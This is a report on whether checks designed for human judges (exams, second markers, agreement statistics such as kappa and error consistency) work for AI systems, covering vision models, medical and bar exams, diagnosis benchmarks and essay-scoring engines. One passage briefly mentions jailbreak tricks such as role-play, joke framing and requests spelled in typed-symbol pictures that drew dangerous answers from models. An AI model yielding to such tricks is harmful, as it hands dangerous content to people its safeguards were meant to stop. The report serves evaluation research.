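# Assessing Machine Failures with Methods Designed for Human Judges

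## What checks on human judgement assume, and how machines differ

Hospital staff mark the limb the surgeon will cut before an operation and count the instruments afterwards. Both checks work because surgeons' mistakes are familiar. Surgeons occasionally open the wrong knee or leave a clamp inside a patient, and the mark and the count catch those mistakes with little effort. *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025) lists both checks alongside double-entry bookkeeping and the casino practice of rotating dealers.

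In this report, human judges are people who assess cases and give verdicts, such as markers, radiologists, recruiters and expert witnesses. They sit exams before they start work. Second readers review their work, statisticians measure how often two judges agree, and auditors look for bias. A person who disputes a verdict can demand reasons or, in court, have a lawyer cross-examine the expert. Hospitals, exam boards, employers and AI developers now apply the same methods to machine-learning systems, which learn their behaviour from patterns in data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Many of these systems are language models, which are trained on text and produce text in reply to an instruction. A machine's output often has the same form as a person's, such as a mark, a diagnosis or a shortlist, so the old check can be used unchanged. Whether it still catches mistakes depends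 on what its inventors assumed about the judge.

### Five assumptions

The inventors seldom wrote these assumptions down, since with people they hardly need saying.

1. Competence on one task predicts competence on related tasks. A medical exam covers a few hundred questions, and the licence covers whatever walks into the clinic.
2. Errors gather on hard cases. A hospital can send the difficult scans to its senior radiologist and leave the rest to a junior one.
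3. Doubt shows. An unsure judge hesitates, asks a colleague or writes "possibly", and the next person knows where to look.
4. Different judges err partly independently. Otherwise a second reader would only repeat the first one's mistakes, at twice the cost.
5. Stated reasons bear on the verdict. An appeal panel that reads a marker's comments supposes that the comments have something to do with the mark.

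These assumptions don't always hold, even for people. Some candidates with high marks become poor doctors, experts can be confident and wrong, markers from the same course share blind spots, and people don't fully understand themselves. But the assumptions hold often enough for institutions to rely on them, and when they fail, colleagues have usually seen that kind of failure before. For a machine, somebody has to test each assumption afresh. High scores in exams written for people have already misled observers about what a model can do on other tasks.

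### Why nobody can simply look inside

An engineer who distrusts a program that calculates bridge loads can read its code. This mostly doesn't work for machine-learning systems because they are opaque, meaning that the people who use or check them cannot follow how they get from input to output. Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks*, distinguished three sources of opacity: deliberate secrecy by companies or states, technical illiteracy, and the characteristics of machine-learning algorithms themselves. The paper's examples include spam filters, fraud detection and credit scoring.

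Secrecy can leave outsiders with no list of past failures from which to guess at future ones, as when a firm that sells credit scores keeps its data and test results to itself. A court order or an auditor's access can solve this. Illiteracy is a different problem. A bank's complaints officer could receive every line of code and still not know which customers the system will misjudge, but the bank can hire an expert. Even then, the work may be too large. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, point out that developers may retrain a system within weeks or months, so that a new version replaces the old one before reviewers have finished with it.

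Some processes are too complex to understand even for people with access and training. Philosophers encountered this problem in computer simulation before machine learning made it common. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not know, at that time, every element of it that matters for knowing the result. The process is essentially opaque if the person, given their nature, could never know all of those elements. Opacity therefore depends on the person as well as the process, and it can change as the person learns, unless it is essential.

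Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, sets aside secrecy and unskilled users and asks what a competent programmer might still not know. The programmer might not know the algorithm (the high-level rule that turns inputs into outputs), how the code carries it out, or what happened on a particular run, with particular hardware and data. Each gap hides different failures. Reading the code would not reveal that cosmic rays had flipped bits in the memory of a balloon-borne telescope, or that a score for predicting reoffending rests on racially biased arrest records.

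Access to the inner workings of neural networks, the layered webs of simple numerical units behind most current AI, can be of little use in predicting their failures. Creel notes that a patient person with the weights of a small network could trace each unit's response to a picture and work out the final classification. That person would still not know why the network got the picture right, or how much any unit contributed. Tracing the network this way explains one picture at a time and doesn't help predict which other pictures it will get wrong. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) adds that the training process is opaque too, even to designers who can watch all of it. Small differences in the starting weights or the training data can lead to a different network, so a checker would have reason to treat a retrained system as partly a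 new judge.

Wood and Rebera give the example of a security service whose object-identification system flags an unarmed man as a threat. A guard who reviews the footage can correct the error, but could not have written a rule beforehand to exclude such errors, because users may not know which mistakes are possible. Comparing one system's results with another's sometimes reveals errors that inspection does not. Creel reports that cosmologists ran the same model through two standard software packages, compared the results and found coding errors that their field had not known about. The comparison served as a second opinion, like those used to check human judges, and it presumably worked because the two packages did not share the faults.

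### The error profile

If a judge's inner workings give no sign that it is likely to fail, assessors have to rely on its mistakes. The error profile of a human or machine judge is the pattern of its mistakes: which cases they occur on, what kind they are, how severe they are, how confidently they are made and how repeatable they are. Two radiologists who each miss one tumour in ten can have quite different profiles, and a hospital would want to know which of them misses the large tumours.

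Schneier and Sanders drew on ordinary experience to describe how people make mistakes. People err at the edges of what they know, so their mistakes cluster, and someone who fails one calculus problem will probably fail the next. Mistakes also come and go with tiredness and distraction. People tend to admit ignorance where they make mistakes, and someone who is bad at calculus will often say so. Language models, they argued, differ in nearly all these respects. Their errors are spread more evenly across subjects, so a model might be as likely to get calculus wrong as to claim that cabbages eat goats, and it sounds just as confident when what it says is absurd.

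Many machine failures resemble human ones. Small changes in the wording of a request can greatly change a model's answer, just as the wording of a poll question can change the public's. Models tend to give familiar place names when asked about exotic ones, much as people answer with whatever comes to mind first. Some lose track of facts in the middle of long documents. Several tricks for getting a model to break its rules, such as pretending to be someone else or passing the request off as a joke, would also work on people. Other tricks would not, such as spelling out the request in pictures made of typed symbols, which one group used to get dangerous answers.

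The essay dates from January 2025 and reports no measurements of its own, so its examples need checking against newer systems. The best-known ones, chatbots that recommended eating rocks and putting glue on pizza, are from 2024 and are poor guides to current models. The essay already noted progress on long documents. On images, *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI* (2026) compared people's descriptions of scenes with those of successive generations of models. The newer models made fewer errors of every type, including missed objects, wrong names and invented details. The only type that remained significant was relying on different regions of the image from those that people use.

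In 2024 there were still many puzzles that people could solve and machines could not. In *H-ARC*, LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024) gave 1,729 people the coloured-grid puzzles of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a test in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples. Of the 400 evaluation puzzles, 225 were solved only by people and 2 only by a system built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. About ten people tried each puzzle, and it counted as solved if any one of them succeeded, which favours the human side. The leading language-model systems of the day failed one puzzle that nearly everybody solved.

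The claims that machines spread their errors evenly and show no doubt do not hold in their simple form for image classifiers. *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compared thirteen classifiers with human annotators on small photographs of animals and vehicles. The machines were right 84.5% to 90% of the time, and the annotators about 82%. The machines did worse on pictures that people hesitated or disagreed over, so their errors were concentrated on hard cases. The classifiers also showed doubt, in a sense, because each attaches a probability to its answer as a measure of confidence, and accuracy rose steeply with that confidence. Human accuracy barely changed with the machines' confidence (a slope of 0.11, against 1.00 for the machines), and people were more accurate than the machines where that confidence was low.

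So some cases were hard for both people and machines, while others were hard for the machines but not especially hard for people. A supervisor who sends an expert only the cases that people find hard would miss the second group. The probability inside a classifier also doesn't establish anything about the tone of a chatbot's prose, which is what Schneier and Sanders had in mind and what most users see.

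### Measuring whether two judges fail on the same cases

The usual starting point for measuring agreement between two people who sort the same items into categories is Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960. Raw agreement overstates how much their judgements have in common, because some of it is luck. Suppose two markers each pass 70% of scripts. If they decided at random, they would both pass 49% and both fail 9%, and so agree on 58%. Kappa is the agreement above that level divided by the maximum possible agreement above it. If the markers agree on 79% of scripts, kappa is (0.79 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or 0.5. A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than expected by luck, and 1 means perfect agreement.

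Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, fed the same formula with something else. They ignored the verdicts and recorded only whether each judge was right or wrong on each trial, by comparison with a reference answer, the verdict that the scorer treats as correct. They called the result error consistency:

error consistency = (observed match − expected match) / (1 − expected match)

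Two judges match on a trial when both are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are p and q, the match rate expected by chance is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). Two judges who are each right 90% of the time should therefore match on 0.81 + 0.01, or 82%, of trials by chance. If they actually match on 94%, their error consistency is (0.94 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.67. In 100 trials, each judge would make ten errors, and seven of those would fall on the same items, compared with one expected by chance.

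Geirhos and colleagues note that a high value is necessary for two judges to work in the same way but does not prove that they do. The measure is also coarse. If a person takes a silhouette of a bear for a dog and a machine takes it for an oven, the two errors count as a match.

Their experiment is now old, but it set the pattern for later ones. Ten people saw altered pictures for 200 milliseconds each and chose among 16 categories such as car, dog and chair. Sixteen convolutional neural networks, then the standard design for image recognition, classified the same pictures. Some pictures were line drawings, some were black silhouettes, and 1,280 were hybrids that combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. On the hybrids, error consistency between two people averaged 0.331. Between people and ResNet-50, a common network, it was 0.068, barely above chance. Another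 network, CORnet-S, had feedback loops modelled on the primate visual system, and its designers regarded it as the best available model of part of that system. Its error consistency was 0.066 with people and 0.711 with ResNet-50. Silhouettes were the only pictures on which the more accurate networks made somewhat more human-like errors.

By 2025 the best vision models had closed the gap with people in accuracy, but they still often erred on different images. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) built six artificial distortions meant to be rare even in training sets collected from the whole web, such as mosaics made of other pictures and images cut into bent vertical strips. They tested 58 vision models, and GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro on a subset, against 19 students who completed 11,400 trials in a darkened laboratory. The best models matched or beat the best student on most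 distortions. Error consistency with people still ranged from 0 to about 0.4, the same range earlier researchers had found for older models.

*More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) tested 45 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 80 of the silhouettes, using the stored answers of the original ten observers for comparison. Thirty-four models were more accurate than the people. Error consistency between two people averaged 0.489, and only four models reached that level, led by Claude Opus 4.6. The other 30 models that beat human accuracy stayed below it, with a median of 78% of the human figure. These levels are far above 0.068, and a few of the best models now fail on silhouettes much as another person would.

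Differences in accuracy explain part of the remaining shortfall. The observers were right about 72% of the time. A model that is right 90% of the time cannot score above roughly 0.44 against them, even if each of its errors falls on a picture that all ten people missed, because people make many errors that the model does not. A model's score on this measure can therefore fall as its accuracy improves. Athreya and Malladi hold that accuracy does not constrain the measure, which seems too strong. Their better evidence is that several models as accurate as the four leaders still scored lower. Small samples also add noise. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) found that researchers had been publishing these values without confidence intervals, and that many reported differences between models were not statistically significant, but it still found a gap between people and machines.

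Results on other visual tasks are mixed. *Human-centered evaluation of data visualization understanding in vision-language models* (2025) compared human and model errors on six tests of chart reading. Every model's error pattern resembled the human pattern far less than two halves of the human sample resembled each other, though the models included GPT-4V, which is now old. In *AppCon-Bench* (2026), a test of how surfaces and materials look, people still beat the openly available models at matching materials when shape or lighting changed. When the task had no reference image to match, several of the larger models did as well as people or better.

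A model's resemblance to people on one task is also a poor guide to its resemblance on the next, which bears on the assumption behind exams. *Testing the Limits of Fine-Tuning for Improving Visual Cognition* (2025) describes a model given extra training on a causal-reasoning task with pictures of block pyramids. Its agreement with people (kappa) was then 0.42 on that task, but −0.03 and 0.01 on two tests with block towers. Athreya and Malladi found a similar pattern without extra training. They ranked their 45 models by agreement with people on four visual-grouping tasks, and the rankings correlated only weakly, between 0.15 and 0.62. Among the simpler image models, the one best at picking the odd colour out was mediocre at picking the odd object out.

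### Reliability and validity

Two terms from testing theory help distinguish such results. Reliability is how consistent a measurement is when someone repeats it or another judge makes it. Validity is how well the measurement supports the conclusions people draw from it.

SigLIP, one of the image models in the silhouette study, processes images without any randomness, so it gets the same score whenever it is shown the same 80 silhouettes under the same conditions. The score is therefore highly reliable, and it is valid evidence that SigLIP can name silhouettes of this kind. Although the score is above the human average, it does not justify testing a new chart on SigLIP instead of on people. The chart's designer needs to know where human readers will make mistakes, and SigLIP's errors follow the human pattern much less closely than those of the leading models.

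Consistency and validity are easier to confuse in people than in machines, and confusing them does less harm. A marker who gives an essay the same mark six months later, having forgotten the first one, has probably responded to something in the essay, because tiredness and mood would otherwise have made the marks differ. A program without randomness always gives the same essay the same mark, even if it only counts commas.

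## Professional and academic exams given to language models

A university can usually tell from twenty well-chosen questions whether a student knows game theory, because people misunderstand a subject in a limited number of ways. For example, someone who believes that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will get nearly every haiku wrong in the same way, so one or two questions are enough to find the mistake.

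Examiners learn the common mistakes from marking and write questions that catch them. The United States Medical Licensing Examination, which most doctors must pass to practise there, is the product of decades of such adjustment. Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, point out that its designers refined it by observing how people performed, and that researchers have compared candidates' marks with their later professional success. They see no compelling reason to assume that the exam does the same job for a language model. Researchers rely on it anyway. Of the 100 most cited papers on medical language models over five years, 60% tested their models on benchmarks made from medical exams. (A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule, which developers use to compare models.)

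### The keystone argument

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) turns the examiner's reasoning into a formal argument. For a concept such as the haiku, X is the set of all texts that bear on it, including every possible definition and every possible poem. An interpretation of the concept is a function f that labels each text in X as valid (1) or invalid (0). Exactly one interpretation, c, is correct. H is the set of interpretations that people hold, which includes c and their misunderstandings.

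Nobody can check a student's verdict on every poem, but a teacher can look for a small set of texts S such that anyone whose interpretation is in H and agrees with c on every text in S must hold c. S is a keystone set if removing any text from it would destroy that property.

Suppose people hold only four views of the haiku. Poem A has 5, 7 and 5 syllables and is about trains. Poem B has 5, 8 and 5 syllables and is about a pond. Poem C also has 5, 7 and 5 syllables and is about trains, but it contains a year written in figures.

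| Interpretation | Poem A | Poem B | Poem C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct: 5-7-5 | yes | no | yes |
| Mistaken: 5-8-5 | no | yes | no |
| Mistaken: any three lines | yes | yes | yes |
| Mistaken: 5-7-5, but only about nature | no | no | no |
| An imaginary model | yes | no | no |

Poems A and B form a keystone set for people because only someone with the correct view accepts A and rejects B. Both poems are needed, since a person who accepts any three lines also gets A right, and a person who insists on nature also gets B right.

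The imaginary model in the last row also passes. It miscounts syllables when a poem contains numerals. None of the four human views would lead to this mistake, so the teacher had no reason to include poem C. Mancoridis and colleagues use the term "potemkin understanding", after the sham villages of Russian legend, for cases where a model agrees with c on a keystone set but does not have the correct interpretation. Each text the model gets wrong, such as poem C, is a potemkin.

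Let L be the set of interpretations that language models can have. The paper's main result is that a keystone set is a valid test for models if L = H, that is, if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways as people. The test would still work if models had only some of the human misunderstandings, or had extra ones that also failed on poems A and B. But someone would have to show this with evidence other than an exam board's records, which contain only human mistakes.

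### Correct definitions and wrong examples

People often take one good definition as evidence that someone understands a concept. If a person can explain clearly what a haiku is, most teachers would trust that person to recognise one. Mancoridis and colleagues therefore looked for cases in which a model defined a concept correctly but could not use it. In one of their examples, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. It then supplied words that did not rhyme when asked to produce text in that scheme, and answered that they did not rhyme when asked about the result. It is hard to think of a human misunderstanding of ABAB that would produce all three answers.

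The experiment covered seven models and 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. The researchers marked the models' definitions themselves and judged 94.2% correct. For each correct definition, they set three more kinds of task on the same concept.

In the classification task, the model had to decide whether an example was an instance of the concept. Economics PhD students supplied the games used as examples. The examples for the biases came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and psychologists decided by majority vote which biases each post showed. In the generation task, the model had to write an instance under constraints, such as an analogy about friendship that used dialogue and the word "gravity". In the editing task, the model had to change an example so that it became an instance or stopped being one.

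The failure rates were 0.55 for classification, 0.40 for generation and 0.40 for editing. Random guessing gets half of yes-or-no questions wrong, so the researchers doubled the classification error rate to make guessing score 1. The models therefore got about 27.5% of the classification questions wrong, a lower error rate than for generation or editing, where the published rates are not doubled.

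Results also varied considerably around the averages. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed none of the generation or editing tasks on psychological biases. Two other models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2-VL, failed every generation task in game theory, though each had only one attempt at each of nine concepts. Some of those tasks were fiddly. One required a three-by-three table of pay-offs with an exact number of Pareto-optimal outcomes (those in which no player can do better without another doing worse), and sometimes also required that no number be repeated. Many people who can define Pareto optimality would fail that task on their first try.

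### How much the experiment supports

The experiment's main weakness is that it lacks a human comparison. Mancoridis and colleagues answer the worry that their tasks were too hard by printing examples of mistakes that a person who understood the concept would not make. These examples show that such mistakes occur, but not how many of the 40% were of that kind. Finding out would require giving the same tasks to people who had defined the concepts correctly. This comparison matters most for the psychological biases, because even psychologists had to settle those labels by vote.

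The formal argument also doesn't allow for slips. It treats every answer as the product of a fixed interpretation, so one wrong answer is enough to show that the interpretation is not c. By this standard, a poet who miscounts the syllables in "fire" doesn't understand haikus. Teachers allow for carelessness in people. It is hard to tell from a failure rate whether a model's scattered errors are more like carelessness or more like a strange concept, and a user who needs the right answer may not care which.

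Defining a concept correctly may be a poor test of understanding it. Many students can recite the quadratic formula without being able to apply it, and a model has read far more definitions than any student. To test this, the researchers required both the definition and several correct classifications before they credited a model with understanding a concept. Performance on further questions improved only modestly. Their measure of success was strict, however, because the model had to answer ten more questions. If all ten answers must be correct, even a careful person who gets one question in twenty wrong would succeed only about 60% of the time.

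A separate, automatic procedure used questions from MMLU, a widely used collection of exam-style questions on many subjects, instead of hand-picked concepts. When a model answered a question correctly, it had to write five related questions, answer them and grade its own answers. It also had to write and grade a subtly wrong answer to each. In one case, Claude answered a question about second cousins correctly and then wrote one about third cousins. It answered that correctly too, but graded its answer as wrong. Across nine models, the rate of disagreement between answer and grade, again doubled, was 0.62. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound on potemkins because the count leaves out cases where a model wrongly approves its own mistake, but the count also includes careless slips in grading.

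The researchers also asked models to produce true and false instances of the 32 concepts and, in a separate query, to classify each one as true or false. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet often contradicted themselves, with doubled rates of 0.64 and 0.61. o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which reason in writing before answering, scored only 0.03 and 0.04. This kind of incoherence had nearly disappeared in some models by early 2025. However, o3-mini scored 0.66 on the procedure with MMLU questions, worse than GPT-4o's score.

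These models are all old now, so their failure rates do not show how often current models can define a concept but misuse it. The argument about keystones does not depend on those rates. Even if newer models made far fewer mistakes, passing a licensing exam would show that they were competent only if the exam's questions could catch the mistakes they still made.

### The bar exam percentile

The best-known exam result for a language model is GPT-4's score on the Uniform Bar Examination, which many American states use to license lawyers. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it announced that the model had passed a simulated version of the exam with a score of 298 out of 400, around the top 10% of test takers. Newspapers widely repeated the percentile.

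A percentile depends on who else sat the exam. In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (2024), Eric Martínez traced GPT-4's reported percentile to a comparison with February candidates. Many of them have already failed in July, and they score well below candidates in general. Compared with July candidates, GPT-4 placed below the 69th percentile overall and at about the 48th on the essays. Martínez estimated that it placed at the 62nd percentile among first-time candidates. Among those who passed, he estimated the 48th percentile overall and about the 15th on the essays. He confirmed the multiple-choice score but found problems with how the essays had been marked.

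GPT-4 is several generations old, so the numbers are only of historical interest. The recalculation corrected the comparison group but still relied on the assumption that the exam measures the same thing in a model as in a law graduate. The gap between GPT-4's multiple-choice and essay results is a reason to doubt that assumption. The bar exam is also a minimum requirement. Graduates who pass it have spent years in law school, and most will start work under someone who checks their drafts. A state relies on this training and supervision as well as the exam score when it licenses them, but a model has only the score.

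### Medical questions, altered and put to real use

One way to find out what produces a good exam score is to change the questions in a way that should not matter. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), Bedi and colleagues replaced the correct option in 68 multiple-choice medical questions with "None of the other answers", which then became the right choice. A doctor who had worked out the diagnosis would see that it was missing from the list. Accuracy fell by about 9 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1 and about 38 for Meta's Llama 3.3. GPT-4o's drop was nearly as large as Llama's.

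The drops in score suggest that some models had relied more on picking out a familiar answer than on reasoning. They probably overstate this reliance, because people also find "none of the above" harder. Measuring how much harder would require a group of doctors to take both versions. Scores fell least for the models that reason in writing before answering.

Another approach is to test how well models help people assess simple medical cases. Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford recruited 1,298 people in Britain for *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025). Each participant read a description of a medical situation and had to decide what might be wrong and whether to call an ambulance, see a doctor or stay at home. Some could consult one of three language models, while a control group used whatever they normally would. The models named a relevant condition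 in 94.9% of cases when given the descriptions directly, but people who consulted them did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than the control group.

So the models had the knowledge, but it was lost in conversation because users left out details or did not recognise the right suggestion among several. A licensing exam for people doesn't need to test for this separately, because medical schools watch students talk to patients on the wards. Bean's team also replaced the participants with patients simulated by a language model, but these did not reproduce the failures seen with real people. The three models tested (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are old. Newer ones may generate better questions, but a higher exam score would not show whether they do.

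### What exam scores do predict

The scores are still useful. Mancoridis and colleagues accept that a model with 95% on a random sample of exam questions should get about 95% on another sample from the same source. The exam is a fair test for a job that consists of such questions, so a publisher who wants a model to answer practice questions for medical students can rely on the score more safely than a hospital can.

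In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) argues that individual benchmarks are noisy, since some contain wrong answers and others have leaked into the training data, but that combining many benchmarks should give a better estimate of an underlying ability. The thesis borrows a statistical method that psychologists use to infer a few traits from many survey questions. Applied without change, the method mostly measures model size. When Kearns accounted for size separately, the estimated abilities predicted scores on benchmarks outside the original set better than existing methods did.

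This is good evidence that scores on one test help predict scores on another. But combining tests cannot remove an error they all share, so if every test relies on questions chosen to catch human misunderstandings, the average will too.

Benchmark designers have done little to check whether their tests are valid. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Human exams and other existing sources supplied questions for 38.2% of them. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, 53.4% offered any evidence that they measured what they were supposed to, and only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. The percentages are approximate because reviewers who coded the same articles agreed only moderately (0.52 on a chance-corrected scale), but only large errors would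 change the overall conclusion.

An exam's design can hide a machine's weakness, and the review gives the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a school competition, as an example. The competition bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A good score would not predict how a model handles larger numbers, a known difficulty for models at the time. Exams for people also seldom repeat a question in different words, because a person who knows the answer will usually give it each time. Bean and colleagues recommend adding reworded questions for language models, whose answers can change with small changes in wording. This amounts to building a new keystone set around the mistakes that models make.

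Alaa and colleagues propose checking medical exams against hospital records. Researchers would match each exam question to real patients with a similar condition and see whether models that do well on the question also diagnose those patients correctly. They could also count how often each condition in the exam occurs among a hospital's patients, since a test full of rare diseases is a poor measure of performance in an ordinary clinic. When Alaa and colleagues tried this approach on clinical data, they found significant gaps between popular benchmarks and medical practice.

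### Diagnosis one step at a time

A medical exam question usually supplies the patient's history, examination and test results in one paragraph, and somebody has already decided which facts matter. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Microsoft, tests diagnosis without that help. It converts 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into exercises that begin with two or three sentences about the patient. The doctor or machine can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis, but can diagnose only once.

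A language model holds the case file and releases a finding only in response to a specific request. If someone orders a test that the original doctors never ran, the model invents a result consistent with the rest of the case, because answering "not available" would reveal that the test wasn't part of the original workup. Doctors reviewed 508 of these replies and found none that revealed the diagnosis. A second model compares the final diagnosis with the published one and scores it from 1 to 5. A score of 4 or 5 means treatment would be largely unchanged, and counts as correct. The exercise also adds up what the tests would have cost.

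One case shows the kind of mistake this format can reveal. A patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. OpenAI's o3, working alone, settled on antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan among other tests, and got the diagnosis wrong at a cost of $3,431. Microsoft's MAI-DxO system has one language model play a panel of five doctors, one of whom argues against the favoured explanation. In this case it also ran on o3, but it asked whether the patient had swallowed sanitiser and reached the right diagnosis for $795. An ordinary exam question would probably have mentioned the sanitiser, so o3's early mistake would not have appeared.

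Microsoft published a larger version of the study in *Science* on 22 October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of the difficult cases. Doctors correctly diagnosed 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without. On a new set of more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the doctors 47%. IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026) reported that the best results came with OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and that the study attributed much of the improvement to the underlying models.

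These results count against the idea that models can only recognise answers in a list. The system had to identify what information was missing and choose the test that would provide it, and it did so much better than the doctors in the comparison. The emergency cases also partly address a criticism of the earlier version, that success on rare diseases might not carry over to common ones.

The comparison with doctors is less informative than it looks, because the doctors were generalists working alone on cases that the journal had picked for their difficulty. In a hospital, such patients would go to specialists. Access to references alone raised the doctors' score by 14 points, so colleagues would probably have raised it further.

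The study has a larger gap as a guide to failure, because none of the journal's patients was healthy or had a harmless complaint. Nori and colleagues therefore could not measure how often the system finds a disease that isn't there. A clinic would need to know this rate first, since most people with a headache do not have a tumour. The headline figure also does not distinguish between kinds of error. The system got roughly 50 of the 304 journal cases wrong. On the scoring scale in the 2025 version, wrong answers include both diagnoses of the right type of disease in the wrong place and diagnoses that would probably lead to harmful treatment.

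The simulated patient also answers every question accurately and in the clinical language of a case file, unlike a frightened person. Bean's participants did badly at this stage, which tests with simulated patients had not predicted.

Researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston came closer to real conditions in a study that *Science* published in April 2026. They used the charts of 76 patients from the hospital's emergency department, as M3 Global Research noted, and graded diagnoses at three points between arrival and admission. OpenAI's o1-preview, a model from 2024, was right or nearly right in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for physicians, according to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026). A 12-point difference among 76 patients is about nine people. The cases were real and had not been selected for teaching, but nurses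 and doctors had already questioned the patients and written the notes that the model used.

Microsoft plans to test MAI-DxO at the same hospital. Patients will interact with the system directly, and researchers will compare its assessments with doctors' independent assessments. The company has not given a start date.

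## Automated essay scoring checked by human markers

Exam boards train markers before they start and keep checking them as they work. To mark the Massachusetts state school tests (MCAS), a person needs a degree and some college courses in the subject. Markers first answer the question, discuss the scoring guide and practise on sample answers, then score a qualifying set. They get two attempts to qualify, and anyone who fails both cannot score that question, according to the state education department's *Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response Questions and Essays*.

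Rhode Island sets the same tests under licence, and the two states' answers go into one pool for marking. According to the Rhode Island Department of Education's *2025 RICAS Technical Report* (2026), supervisors mix in answers whose correct score they already know. A second marker scores a random share of the answers without seeing the first score. If a marker's scores start to drift, supervisors reread that person's work and can void a stretch of it and have other people score it again.

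In Texas, two people score every essay that goes to human markers. If their scores differ by more than one point, an expert decides the score.

Re-marking a sample of essays works well for checking human markers because their errors tend to be consistent. A marker who is too harsh on one essay is usually too harsh on the next, so re-marking fifty essays can reveal a problem that affects five thousand.

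Several American states now apply the same routine to scoring engines. A scoring engine is a program that learns from essays scored by people and predicts the score a person would give a new one. The first, Project Essay Grade (PEG), dates from 1966 and used features such as word count, sentence length and punctuation. Its current version, which Rhode Island uses, calculates about 850 measures of each essay and looks for the combination that best predicts human scores.

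### Quadratic weighted kappa

Cohen's kappa treats all disagreements alike, which doesn't suit essays, since a gap of one point matters much less than a gap of five. Testing bodies therefore use quadratic weighted kappa, which squares each gap:

quadratic weighted kappa = 1 − (average squared gap observed) / (average squared gap expected by chance)

The chance figure is the average squared gap expected if the engine's scores were shuffled at random among the essays. Suppose a person and two engines score the same ten essays from 0 to 4.

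| Essay | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Engine A | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Engine B | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

For both engines, the average squared gap expected by chance is 2.4. Engine A is one point out on four of the ten essays, so its observed average is 0.4 and its kappa is 1 − 0.4/2.4, or 0.83. Engine B agrees with the person more often, on eight essays, but it is two points out on the other two, so its average is 0.8 and its kappa is only 0.67.

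### Approving an engine

For each writing question, Rhode Island's contractor aimed to collect 2,000 human-scored answers from field tests, and held out about 15% of them to test the engine. To pass, an engine must have a kappa with human scores that is at least 0.65 and less than 0.10 below the kappa between two human markers. Its average score must also be within 0.15 standard deviations of the human average, which guards against an engine that is generally harsh or lenient.

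All 20 scoring models that Rhode Island used in 2025 passed, and most agreed with human markers about as well as two humans agreed with each other. The narrowest pass was for scoring the development of ideas on one grade 8 question, where kappa was 0.797 for the engine and 0.891 for the human markers.

Texas applies similar limits to its STAAR tests. The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* adds that on short answers the engine's exact agreement rate should be no more than 5.25 percentage points below the human rate. Essay scores, which sum two readings, need a kappa of at least 0.70.

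Contractors approve an engine one question at a time, which avoids a weakness of licensing exams because nobody has to assume that an engine that can score one essay question can score another. In 2024, for example, New Hampshire went back to human marking because the engine had not yet been trained on a new batch of writing prompts (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2024).

An engine can have a good kappa and still give many students a doubtful score. On the grade 6 essay in Texas, the engine's kappa with human scores for ideas was 0.88, well above the limit. But for 12.9% of the essays in a random sample, its score differed from the human score by at least two points on a scale of 0 to 6.

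### Essays that fooled the engines

Agreement statistics also depend on the essays in the sample. Longer essays tend to be better, so scores from an engine that rewards length will usually agree with those of human markers, as long as students write in good faith.

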